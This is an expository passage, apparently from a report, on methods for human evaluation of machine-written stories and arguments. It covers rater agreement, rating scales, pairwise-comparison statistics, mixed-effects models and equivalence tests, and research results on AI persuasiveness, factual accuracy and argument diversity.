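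Many workers barely read the stories. Amazon recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the gaps between submissions showed a true average of 22 seconds. On average, about 42 percent of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. Requiring a near-perfect approval record hardly changed that share, probably because clients rarely reject work. When Karpinska and colleagues removed the fast workers from one batch of human stories, the average coherence rating rose from 3.92 to 4.33.

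*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that crowd workers tend to judge a text more by its form than by its content. GPT-2's writing often had poor form, so even the teachers' success with it doesn't show that they could rank today's models. Experts sometimes agree with one another more than lay readers do, as Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers did, but the law graduates' ratings show that a qualification doesn't guarantee better agreement.

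Crowd workers can cost more than local students once unusable answers are discarded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), workers decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English.

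Some workers now use chatbots to do the task. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had seen answers they believed a language model had written. The true share is probably higher, because 60 percent of those with more than five years' experience reported seeing such answers. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

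These figures concern written answers, and nobody knows how many raters get their scores from a chatbot. The researchers who spotted AI use most often cited a machine-like style and suspiciously fast work. AI use would be harder to catch in ratings because a numerical score has no writing style.

Agreement could even rise if raters cheated by pasting stories into the same chatbot. When Chhun and colleagues had one language model score the same stories three times, the reliability of its average score was between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six dimensions, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 for three people. Researchers could mistake raters who cheated for unusually careful ones, so they should check how long raters took when agreement is very high on a subjective dimension such as surprise.

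Only 22 percent of the papers Mei and colleagues reviewed described any procedure for ensuring the quality of ratings, and only 6 percent described filtering out bad data.

### Repeating a published evaluation

Repeating the whole evaluation with new raters is a stronger test than measuring agreement within one panel. Karpinska and colleagues did this on a small scale by giving the same 200 human stories to different workers on three days, with the same pay and entry requirements. Average relevance was 3.71 on each of the first two days and 3.46 on the third. Alpha for grammar was 0.21, then −0.03, then 0.18. Because the stories were identical, these results suggest that a quarter-point gap between two models could come from a change of raters alone.

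Chiang and Lee partly repeated Karpinska and colleagues' work with English teachers, using the same story source, model and four dimensions. Like the first panel, the new teachers preferred the human stories and agreed less with one another about the machine's. It is reassuring that this broad result held with a different panel, though the gap between GPT-2 and human writers was wide.

Attempts to repeat published evaluations have gone badly. Anya Belz and colleagues reported in 2023 that missing information, unresponsive authors and flawed experiments made it impossible to assess how reproducible earlier human evaluations were. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), which cites Belz's work, attributes the problem partly to past reporting standards, but adds that text quality may be inherently difficult to quantify.

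Reporting is still poor. Mei and colleagues listed 20 items a reader would need, such as the instructions, the raters' pay and the recruitment method. The typical paper reported seven. Fifteen percent of papers didn't give the number of texts, and 23 percent didn't give the number of raters. Papers that did give the number of texts used a median of 170. If a paper doesn't describe its procedure, an outside team that gets a different result can't tell whether the difference comes from the raters or the procedure.

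### Long texts

All of these problems get worse with length. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, built a collection of machine-written books averaging about 49,000 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes more than three hours, so five raters would need over 160 hours in total to read ten books each. A rater who finishes a book in one sitting will be tired by the end, and one who spreads the reading over a week has more time to forget details that a later chapter contradicts.

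Shetty and colleagues asked less of their raters, who were ten volunteers from their university. They chose ten books, one by each model, and picked five random passages from each, in order. Raters answered five questions about each passage and five about the book as a whole, all on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.17. Shetty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the task being subjective and the books being so long that the stories were hard to follow.

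They add that 70 percent of ratings were within one point of each other, so most disagreements were minor. This is weak evidence of agreement, because most scores were in the upper half of the scale. Two people choosing at random among 3, 4 and 5 would be within a point of each other 78 percent of the time.

Coherence averaged 4.3 for the passages and 3.8 for the whole books, and all ten books scored lower as a whole. The books may have been less coherent than their passages. But the raters had seen only five passages, so they may have marked a book down for gaps that the unread chapters filled.

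Raters who read random passages are also very unlikely to find a contradiction. Suppose a character loses an arm in one 500-word stretch of a 49,000-word book and plays the violin in another. The book has 98 such stretches, and a rater who reads five of them has about a 0.2 percent chance of seeing both (5/98 × 4/97). Reading half the book would raise the chance only to about a quarter. Sampling would also miss an abandoned subplot or a scene repeated in slightly different words.

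Raters can score fluency from passages, because faults that recur throughout a book, such as clumsy sentences or stilted dialogue, will show up in almost any sample. To assess consistency, researchers could choose linked passages, such as every scene with a particular character, and ask raters to list contradictions. To score completeness, a rater has to read the whole book, since they can't otherwise know whether the story resolves its central conflict.

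## Comparing machine and human writing on one scale

Suppose raters in a study give a model's stories an average of 4.2 out of 5 and human stories 4.0, and there are enough raters to make both averages reliable. The 0.2 gap means little until we know who wrote the human stories, how the raters used the scale, how many stories they read and whether they wanted the same things from a story.

### Whose writing the machine has to beat

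Human baselines range from hobbyists' stories on the web to fiction that a magazine bought and edited. *The Reader is the Metric*, by Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and Víctor Fresno, combines five datasets of story ratings with very different baselines. For four of them, it reports how often readers preferred the machine's text.

| Human baseline | Machine writer | Readers | Machine favored |
|---|---|---|---|
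| Film synopses from public databases, lightly edited | BART-large, a small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Five stories by writing students | 12 language models | 10 creative-writing students | 23.0% |
| Synopses of imaginary films by the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 literary critics | 13.1% |
| *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

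BART-large, the weakest machine writer in the table, has the highest rate. Its writing was compared with 80-word film descriptions, while the writing of the models in the last row was compared with work by professional authors and the magazine's editors.

The readers and the models also change from row to row, so the table can't isolate the effect of the baseline. The law professors' study is better evidence because the machine answers stayed the same. The machine would have won easily if the study had included only the weakest professor, but would have tied with the strongest.

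The machine scores can be misleading in the same way. In the second row, GPT-4 had the highest average score and beat the human writers on most dimensions, but the 23 percent figure comes from pooling it with 11 other models. In the third row, GPT-4 did significantly better when it wrote from Pron's titles than from its own.

Comparisons with "expert" writers need to describe the experts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, the models competed with graduate writing students aged 25 to 35, several of whom had contracts with major publishers. These were promising writers near the start of their careers, so a model's win over them on a passage of up to 450 words in Margaret Atwood's style does not show that it would beat Atwood herself.

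The right human baseline depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. A newspaper considering replacing its freelancers should compare the model with freelancers' articles after the usual editing. The study should also state how long the writers had and what they were paid, because an unpaid volunteer with 50 minutes will write a worse story than the same person with a fee and a week.

### What a point on the scale is worth

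The points on a rating scale are in order but may not be evenly spaced. A rater may think a 5 is far better than a 4 and a 4 barely better than a 3, but averaging treats the steps as equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers made this assumption and only one justified it.

Averages can also hide whose stories readers would prefer in a direct comparison. In this invented example, a model and two novelists each write six stories, and readers comparing two stories always choose the one with the higher score.

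| Writer | Scores | Average | Comparisons won against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | – |
| Novelist A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 67% |
| Novelist B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 33% |

All three averages are 3.0, yet by win rate novelist A beats the model and novelist B loses to it. Neither the average nor the win rate is wrong. A magazine that has to print everything it commissions should worry about A's two failures, which the win rate does not show, while one that prints only the best two stories should hire B. If readers value a 5 at 7 points, B's average rises to 3.67 and the other two stay at 3.0.

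Rounding can even put the worse writer ahead. Suppose a rater privately values one writer's two stories at 2.1 and 3.1 and another's at 2.9 and 3.0, and always rounds up. The first writer gets a 3 and a 4, and the second gets two 3s. The first writer's average is then 3.5 to the second's 3.0, although the rater prefers the second, by 2.95 to 2.6. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart. Most comparisons between good writers are that close, including 4.2 against 4.0. With many stories the rounding errors should largely cancel, unless one writer's stories tend to fall just above the cutoffs.

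Raters also use different parts of a scale. On a 100-point scale, one may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. If both score the same human and machine texts, this difference doesn't affect the gap between the two sources' average scores. But if the strict rater reads mostly human stories, the human average will be too low relative to the machine average. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raters' scales are comparable only if everyone agrees on what the best and worst possible texts look like. Raters of translations can be shown a correct and an incorrect translation, but nobody can show raters of stories the best possible story.

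They propose asking raters to read samples from two systems and estimate how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. They tested this on stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes, expecting raters to prefer the larger models. The new method produced all five results they expected, while a five-point scale produced two. This supports the new method only to the extent that the expectations were correct. One supposed failure of the scale was that raters scored the largest GPT-3 above human writers, but Xie and colleagues' raters also preferred GPT-3 on prompted fiction, so the scale may have been right.

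### Standards that move

Raters judge a text partly by comparing it with the others they are shown. Karpinska and colleagues had crowd workers score the same GPT-2 stories either alone or beside a human story written from the same prompt.

| Dimension | GPT-2 alone | GPT-2 beside a human story |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 3.94 | 3.82 |
| Coherence | 3.82 | 3.39 |
| Relevance | 3.44 | 2.70 |
| Likability | 3.42 | 2.99 |

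The relevance score for the same stories fell by 0.74, more than three times the gap between 4.2 and 4.0, which brought it closer to the 2.54 that the English teachers gave.

Raters' standards also change over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". They kept only votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs of models that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent, with an increase in every pair.

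The rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the difficulty and language of the questions. It also appeared among votes from the same internet address, at 1.9 percentage points a month, so harder questions and a change in who was voting don't seem to fully explain it. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison made no difference, so voters seem to have adjusted slowly as AI in general improved. The ranking was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair won a steady share of the votes that picked a winner.

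These voters were judging chatbot answers to their own questions, and readers of short stories may adjust their expectations more slowly. But the result is a good reason not to compare a model's 4.2 from 2026 with a human writer's 4.0 from 2023, because the 2023 readers expected less of machines and perhaps less of any text.

The gap between human and machine scores can also differ between studies. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, teachers rated human stories 3.69 for likability and GPT-2's 2.96, a gap of 0.73. In Chiang and Lee's study, teachers rated the same kinds of story and the gap was 1.19.

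Researchers can link studies by including the same reference texts in each. If those texts score 0.3 lower in a new study, its raters are probably stricter by about that much. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this by estimating each month's rise in harshness from other models' pairs and subtracting it from a given model's own pairs. This cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

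### From win rates to a score gap

Comparisons avoid many of these problems, but a list of wins and losses isn't a scale. The usual way to turn one into the other is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every writer, or every text, a score, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

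A computer then finds the scores that best fit all the results. With only two writers, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If a model wins 75 percent of comparisons with human writers, as the law professors' study roughly found, its odds are 75 to 25, or 3, and the gap is ln 3, about 1.1.

| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scoring writer wins |
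|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1.1 | 75% |
| 2.2 | 90% |
| 3.5 | 97% |

The unit of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary, but a gap between two scores is meaningful once a reader knows the formula that converts it to a win rate. *MAUVE* (2021), which proposes an automatic measure of how closely machine text resembles human text, divides the gap by 100 in its formula, so a 75 percent win rate appears as a gap of 110.

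Converting a gap between average ratings into a win rate requires knowing how much individual stories' scores vary. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a story by a writer averaging 4.2 will outscore one by a writer averaging 4.0 about 56 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the figure is 68 percent.

Differences between Bradley–Terry scores add, so researchers can compare writers whose texts were never judged against each other. If a model scores 1.1 above students and students score 1.1 above schoolchildren, the model should score 2.2 above schoolchildren and win 90 percent of comparisons with them. This works only if a single score per writer is enough to predict how often each writer beats the others.

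Salinas and colleagues' results suggest that a single scale is only roughly enough. Gemini beat NotebookLM in about 60 percent of their direct comparisons, a gap of 0.39 in log-odds. NotebookLM beat the professors 75 percent of the time, so on a single scale Gemini should have beaten them in about 80 percent of comparisons, but it won 76 percent. Some of this difference may be chance. The qualities that make one machine answer better than another may also matter less when the comparison is with a professor's hurried answer.

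The same method can score single texts. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, describe how Gienapp and colleagues turned crowd workers' comparisons into scores for 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. The workers compared 13,952 pairs on each dimension, so each argument appeared in about 22 pairs. Ocampo and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce the rankings. They count a tie as one win for each side, which pulls the two scores together.

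Webis (2020), the research group that published the dataset, rescaled the scores relative to the collection's average, so a score of 0.5 means above average for these arguments. A machine-written argument can be scored on that scale only after someone compares it with arguments from the collection.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that scores from pairwise comparisons are more reliable than experts' direct ratings, but the method requires many comparisons. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* recommends reducing the work with best-worst scaling, in which a rater picks the best and worst texts in a small set. With four texts, those two choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs.

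Comparing two texts can't show whether either is good. If every writer in a study improved equally, their Bradley–Terry scores would stay the same. Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" button lets raters say that neither response is good, and researchers who use comparisons could add a similar question, such as whether the rater would publish the better text.

### Three stories, thousands of raters

A study that compares human and machine writing uses a sample of readers and a sample of the texts that its human writers and models could have produced. Researchers usually treat only the readers as a sample.

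Suppose the quality of a source's stories has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, ratings of the same story have a standard deviation of 1.2, and each rater reads one story. The table shows the standard error of the gap between a model and human writers, calculated with and without the variation among stories.

| Stories per source | Raters per source | Standard error, raters only | Standard error, raters and stories |
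|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With three stories per source and 1,000 raters, a gap of 0.2 is only about half a standard error. If the calculation ignores variation between stories, the same gap looks like almost four standard errors, which would normally be very strong evidence. Adding 9,000 raters per source makes no visible difference, because they only measure the same six stories more precisely.

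Which standard error to use depends on the claim. The smaller one is enough to claim that readers preferred these three ChatGPT stories to these three human ones, but claiming that ChatGPT writes better stories than people requires the larger one. Sears and Weisberg's six-story experiment can therefore support a claim about its own stories, but hardly one about ChatGPT and people in general.

Using few texts also makes real differences harder to detect. If the true gap were half a point, a large difference on a five-point scale, a study with three stories per source would have at most about a 23 percent chance of detecting it, however many raters it recruited. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that the standard methods for choosing a sample size fail here because they assume the materials contribute no random variation. In the example, a standard error of 0.1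 would require at least 50 stories per source, even with unlimited raters.

Researchers can account for both kinds of variation with a mixed-effects model, which splits each score into parts:

score = overall average + effect of source + rater's leniency + story's quality + leftover noise

The main quantity to estimate is the effect of source, meaning whether a machine or a human wrote the story. The model treats raters' leniency and stories' quality as random draws, estimates how widely each varies, and widens the uncertainty about the source effect accordingly. Raters and stories are "crossed" when each rater scores several stories and each story has several raters. Crossing makes it possible to distinguish a harsh rater from a bad story. Researchers can also let the preference between machine and human writing vary by rater. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise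 Comparisons?* says the method's real advantage over simpler tests is that its results can generalize to new materials.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* found that effects in brain-imaging experiments shrank when the analysis treated the materials as a sample from a larger set. It points out that many researchers trust comparisons between small sets of pictures or words, though few would trust a comparison of five people with five others.

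Some research on machine writing still treats repeated responses from the same judges, or about the same documents, as independent. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) did this with 1,999 responses from 251 judges about 41 documents, and its simple test produced a p-value of 0.0002. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is weaker than this p-value suggests and that a mixed-effects model would be a better test.

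The number of writers can matter as well as the number of texts. Pron wrote all 60 of his synopses himself, so they show how GPT-4 compares with him but very little about how it compares with other novelists. Similarly, a thousand stories that one model wrote from one prompt show little about other models or prompts.

### When a tie is really a tie

Studies that find no significant difference between a model and human writers often report that the model has reached parity, but a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. To support a claim of parity, researchers need to decide in advance the largest gap that would be too small to matter, called the equivalence margin, and then show that any actual gap is smaller.

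A quarter of a point is a defensible margin on a five-point scale. Karpinska and colleagues' scores moved by that much when only the raters changed, so a smaller gap between machine and human ratings could hardly be the basis for a decision.

If a model's stories average 4.05 and human stories average 4.00, with 30 stories per source and the standard error of 0.14 from the table, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from −0.22 to 0.32. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

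An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a gap as large as the margin in either direction. It consists of two one-sided tests:

- Is the gap above −0.25? The estimate is 0.30 above that limit, or 2.1 standard errors, which is enough.
- Is the gap below 0.25? The estimate is 0.20 below that limit, or 1.4 standard errors. The test needs 1.645, so this fails.

Both tests have to succeed, so the study was too small to show either a difference or equivalence. With 100 stories per source, the standard error would be 0.09 and the same averages would pass both tests, at 3.4 and 2.2 standard errors. The model's stories would then be equivalent to the human ones within a quarter of a point. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin is an easier way to get the same answer.

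With enough data, a gap can be statistically significant even if hardly anyone would notice it. This would be the case if the model scored 0.10 higher than human writers, with a standard error of 0.02.

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe general readers as "at parity" on whether the instructed models or the human writers better captured an author's style. The odds ratio was 1.06 (95 percent interval 0.90 to 1.25). That ratio is the square of the machine's odds of winning, so the machine won 50.7 percent of comparisons (interval 48.7 to 52.8 percent). This result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points, so the claim of parity is much better supported than most. But the interval is probably too narrow, because it allows for differences among readers but not among passages.

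A 50 percent win rate can also come from raters who are guessing. These readers agreed on style barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.10. But readers from the same population chose the fine-tuned models' passages 80 percent of the time on the same question, so they could notice a large difference in style. Any study meant to show parity should include a comparison like this, in which raters are expected to find a difference.

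Salinas and colleagues' claim that the models performed similarly to the best professor is weaker. The difference between Gemini and that professor was not significant, but the professor answered only ten questions.

### Two kinds of reader

*The Reader is the Metric*, which covers 1,471 stories and 101 readers, found clusters of readers. This suggests that a panel is often a mixture of populations, not a sample of one as assumed so far.

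Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, the range of topics and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a separate program to predict which of two stories that reader had scored higher from the differences in those features. Each reader's profile recorded how much each feature helped the prediction. An algorithm then sorted the profiles into two groups without any information about who the readers were.

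One group consisted mainly of lay readers, namely the business students and the crowd workers who had rated Chhun and colleagues' stories. Their choices depended most on sentence length and structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. Most of the critics and professional writers were in the other group, whose choices depended on thematic range, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. The creative-writing students were split between the two.

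Readers with different priorities could reach opposite verdicts on GPT-4 and Pron. GPT-4's synopses were far more cheerful, averaging 0.78 on the program's measure of positive feeling against 0.05 for Pron's, and their tone varied much less. A reader who cares about emotional range will mark GPT-4 down for this, but one who mainly wants a clear synopsis may not notice.

The evidence has a serious gap because each group of readers rated different stories on a different score sheet, so the groups' profiles may partly reflect the stories. Critics might rate 80-word film descriptions much as lay readers would, since such texts have little thematic range to reward. Some of the business students saw author labels, so not all of their ratings were blind. The average scores for variety of vocabulary in the film synopses are also clearly wrong, because they are negative and the formula doesn't allow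 negative values.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment fills part of the gap, because its trained writers and general readers chose between the same passages and still disagreed. Together the two studies are good evidence that readers differ systematically, but the features that separate them are less certain.

The average rating therefore depends on the mix of readers. Suppose lay readers give the model's stories 4.4 and experts give them 3.4, while both groups give the human stories 4.0. A panel of 80 percent lay readers and 20 percent experts will produce the result at the start of this section, 4.2 for the model and 4.0 for the human writers. That 0.2 difference describes neither group, since lay readers prefer the model's stories by 0.4 and experts prefer the human stories by 0.6. With equal numbers of each, the model would average 3.9, and it falls behind the human writers whenever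 lay readers make up less than 60 percent of the panel.

A larger panel with the same mix of readers would only estimate the 4.2 more precisely. A publisher would learn more from the two separate gaps, which it could weight by the share of each kind of reader among its customers.

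## Ratings checked against persuasion, accuracy and variety

Effectiveness scores are predictions of how readers will react to an argument. Researchers can test them by asking people how strongly they agree with a position, having them read an argument for it, and then asking again. A control group that doesn't read the argument shows how much answers drift on their own. The argument's measured effect is the readers' average change minus the control group's.

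### Judged and measured persuasion

Health campaign designers often show draft messages to a test audience, ask how convincing each one is, and use the highest-rated one. In 2018 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons of two messages for which researchers had both judgments of persuasiveness and measured effects. The message that people judged more persuasive was actually more persuasive in 58 percent of the comparisons, which is not significantly better than chance.

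*The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007) pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes, which defenders of these judgments can cite. But this correlation compares people with one another, and a campaign needs to compare messages. In the invented example below, six Harwick residents each read one of two letters in favor of closing the footbridge. They rated the letter's persuasiveness from 1 to 10, and their support for the closure then rose by the number of points shown.

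| Letter | Judged persuasiveness | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 3 (average 6) | 7, 4, 1 (average 4) |
| B | 8, 5, 2 (average 5) | 8, 5, 2 (average 5) |

Across the six readers, the correlation between a letter's rating and how far it changed the reader's mind is 0.92. Yet letter A was rated higher, and letter B changed minds more. This can happen if some readers are easily impressed, so that they rate any letter generously and also change their minds more. The correlation then mostly reflects differences between readers.

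O'Keefe's 58 percent probably understates how well judges can choose between drafts. Two drafts for the same campaign may have nearly equal effects, and measured effects contain errors, so even a perfect judge would sometimes seem to choose wrongly. The figure is a good reason to distrust small gaps in effectiveness scores, but a weaker reason to distrust large ones.

Judged and measured persuasion moved together in a study with larger differences. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

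| Persuader | Average effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings can therefore reflect a large difference in persuasiveness. But these raters were the people being persuaded, so they could judge an argument's strength by whether it had changed their minds, which an outside rater can't do.

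Outside raters in the debate study described earlier found Llama 3.1 about as convincing as experienced debaters, but newer AI systems changed more minds than a group that included four world champions. The models and formats differed, so this doesn't prove the outside raters missed anything.

### Which kind of persuasion

Most ratings concern a text read from start to finish, and text alone persuades less than conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people by about 10. The model with the best-rated essays may therefore not be the most persuasive in conversation.

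An author label can also affect ratings and persuasion differently. Readers rate creative writing lower when they think AI wrote it, but *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no clear loss of persuasion when AI-written policy messages were labeled as AI-written. The messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average, and by 1.04 points less with an AI label than with a human one. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more, so the study doesn't rule out that the AI label reduced the messages' effect by more than a quarter.

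*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that an AI conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behavior. Giving people information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes and the worst for getting them to act, for example by signing a petition. People who reported learning more from a strategy also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they were no more likely to act (−0.16).

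AI succeeded at both in the 2026 experiments, using a different approach for each. To raise money for Save the Children, the AI described what individual donations achieve. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

Effects on attitudes also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An effectiveness score alone doesn't show whether the change it predicts will last an afternoon or a year, so a researcher has to decide which outcome matters before checking the score against it.

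### Persuasive and wrong

In the 2026 experiments, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect among 13 groups of conversations. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

Participants were very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If these participants had scored credibility, their scores would probably not have reflected most of the errors.

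In the 2025 experiments, a language model that could search the web checked 466,769 claims. Its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall under the conditions that raised persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Under those instructions, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under others.

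The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, which made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model trying to produce many facts runs out of true ones, which would also explain why the trade-off might ease as models improve. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7 percent of them passed the accuracy threshold. This is one chatbot at one time, but it suggests that a chatbot can be persuasive without being less accurate.

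Coherence scores are no guide to accuracy either, since an invented account can be perfectly coherent. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) compares its system for writing persuasive arguments with four simpler methods, using three language models and three collections of topics. An automated judge scored the arguments from 0 to 5. Across the 45 combinations of method, model and topic collection, average coherence ranged from 4.20 to 4.68, while factual accuracy ranged from 2.88 to 4.08.

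### Marking errors one by one

Suppose a model writes an article about the Harwick council meeting from the reporter's notes. The article gives the cyclist a broken ankle instead of the broken wrist in the notes, and adds that "residents welcomed the decision", which isn't in the notes. A rater might give the article 3 out of 5 for accuracy, and might give the same score to another article with a wrong price and a wrong date.

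Span annotation, the error-marking task described earlier, would distinguish the two articles. In the first, the rater would mark "ankle" as a contradiction and "residents welcomed the decision" as a claim that is impossible to check. A researcher can still turn the marks into a score, and other people can check each mark.

Agreement is harder to measure for marked errors than for scores, because raters may mark the same error differently. If one marks "ankle" and another marks "broke her ankle", the five shared characters cover all of the first mark and a third of the second. Kasner and colleagues combine such proportions by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure. Here it is 2 × 1 × 0.33 / (1 + 0.33), or 0.5. The strict version of the measure gives no credit if the raters chose different categories.

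The researchers tested people and language models on weather forecasts, product descriptions, soccer reports, translations and propaganda in news articles. For the forecasts, descriptions and reports, they gave 230 crowd workers a qualifying test and kept the best 50. By the researchers' own check, 49.5 percent of the language models' marks were completely correct, rising to 56.5 percent for models that reason at length before answering. The qualified crowd workers did about as well. These are poor results, but wrong marks are easy to spot and discard, unlike wrong overall scores. The models date from early 2025, so current ones are probably better.

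Span annotation, like coverage scoring, requires access to the facts. It also handles omissions badly, because a missing fact leaves no words to mark. Annotators would have no way to record the mayor's silence about the $90,000 repair unless the instructions included a separate question about what the text left out.

### Many essays, one argument

Even a careful rater can also miss a fault that doesn't show in any single text. *Argument Collapse* measures how often essays on the same question make the same argument. The human essays were 1,039 short responses to 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote essays on the same questions.

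For each essay, an automated judge identified the main argument and decided whether it substantially overlapped with others in the same debate. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group, where the human writers are one group and the models another. A larger group has more chances of a match, so the measure estimates what would happen if both groups were the same size:

unique rate = average of C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

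n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the size of the sample, and d is the number of other arguments in the group that overlap with a given argument. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. The fraction is the chance that a random sample containing the argument includes no others that overlap with it.

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility, and so did two of the nine human writers. If the other seven writers each had an argument of their own, each of them counts as 1. With samples of five, the two matching writers each count as C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35 / 70 = 0.5. The human unique rate is then (7 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 9, or 89 percent. Each model's argument matches the other four, so d is 4 and the fraction is C(0, 4) / C(4, 4) = 0, which makes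 the models' unique rate zero.

| Group | Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 65.3% | 78.6% |
| Models | 3.4% | 18.4% |

The models also gave similar reasons when arguing for the same conclusion. Among *New York Times* essays with the same main argument, 41.0 percent of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'. The human writers tended to use specific cases, such as a particular hurricane, while the models used general principles.

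The size of the gap depends partly on the study's design. Editors invited the human writers and presumably wanted a range of views, so five people picked at random would probably agree more often. For the main arguments, the researchers reduced each model's essays to one representative argument, which leaves out any variety within a model. Neither choice is likely to explain a gap of 65.3 percent to 3.4 percent.

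When the prompt told a model to write a set of essays with different arguments, the unique rate rose considerably, to between 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, which is above the human rate. But the human writers had not made many of these new arguments, and a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments they had made. All five models together produced 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8 percent of those that only one person had made.

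Scores for individual texts don't measure this kind of sameness. If five essays on the footbridge each score 4.2, the average is 4.2 whether they make five arguments or one. A model could raise its average by submitting its best essay every time. Raters have to see several texts together to measure variety. This may be easier than scoring quality, since two people who judged whether pairs of main arguments substantially overlapped reached a kappa of 0.80, higher than the agreement on quality in most of the studies described earlier.

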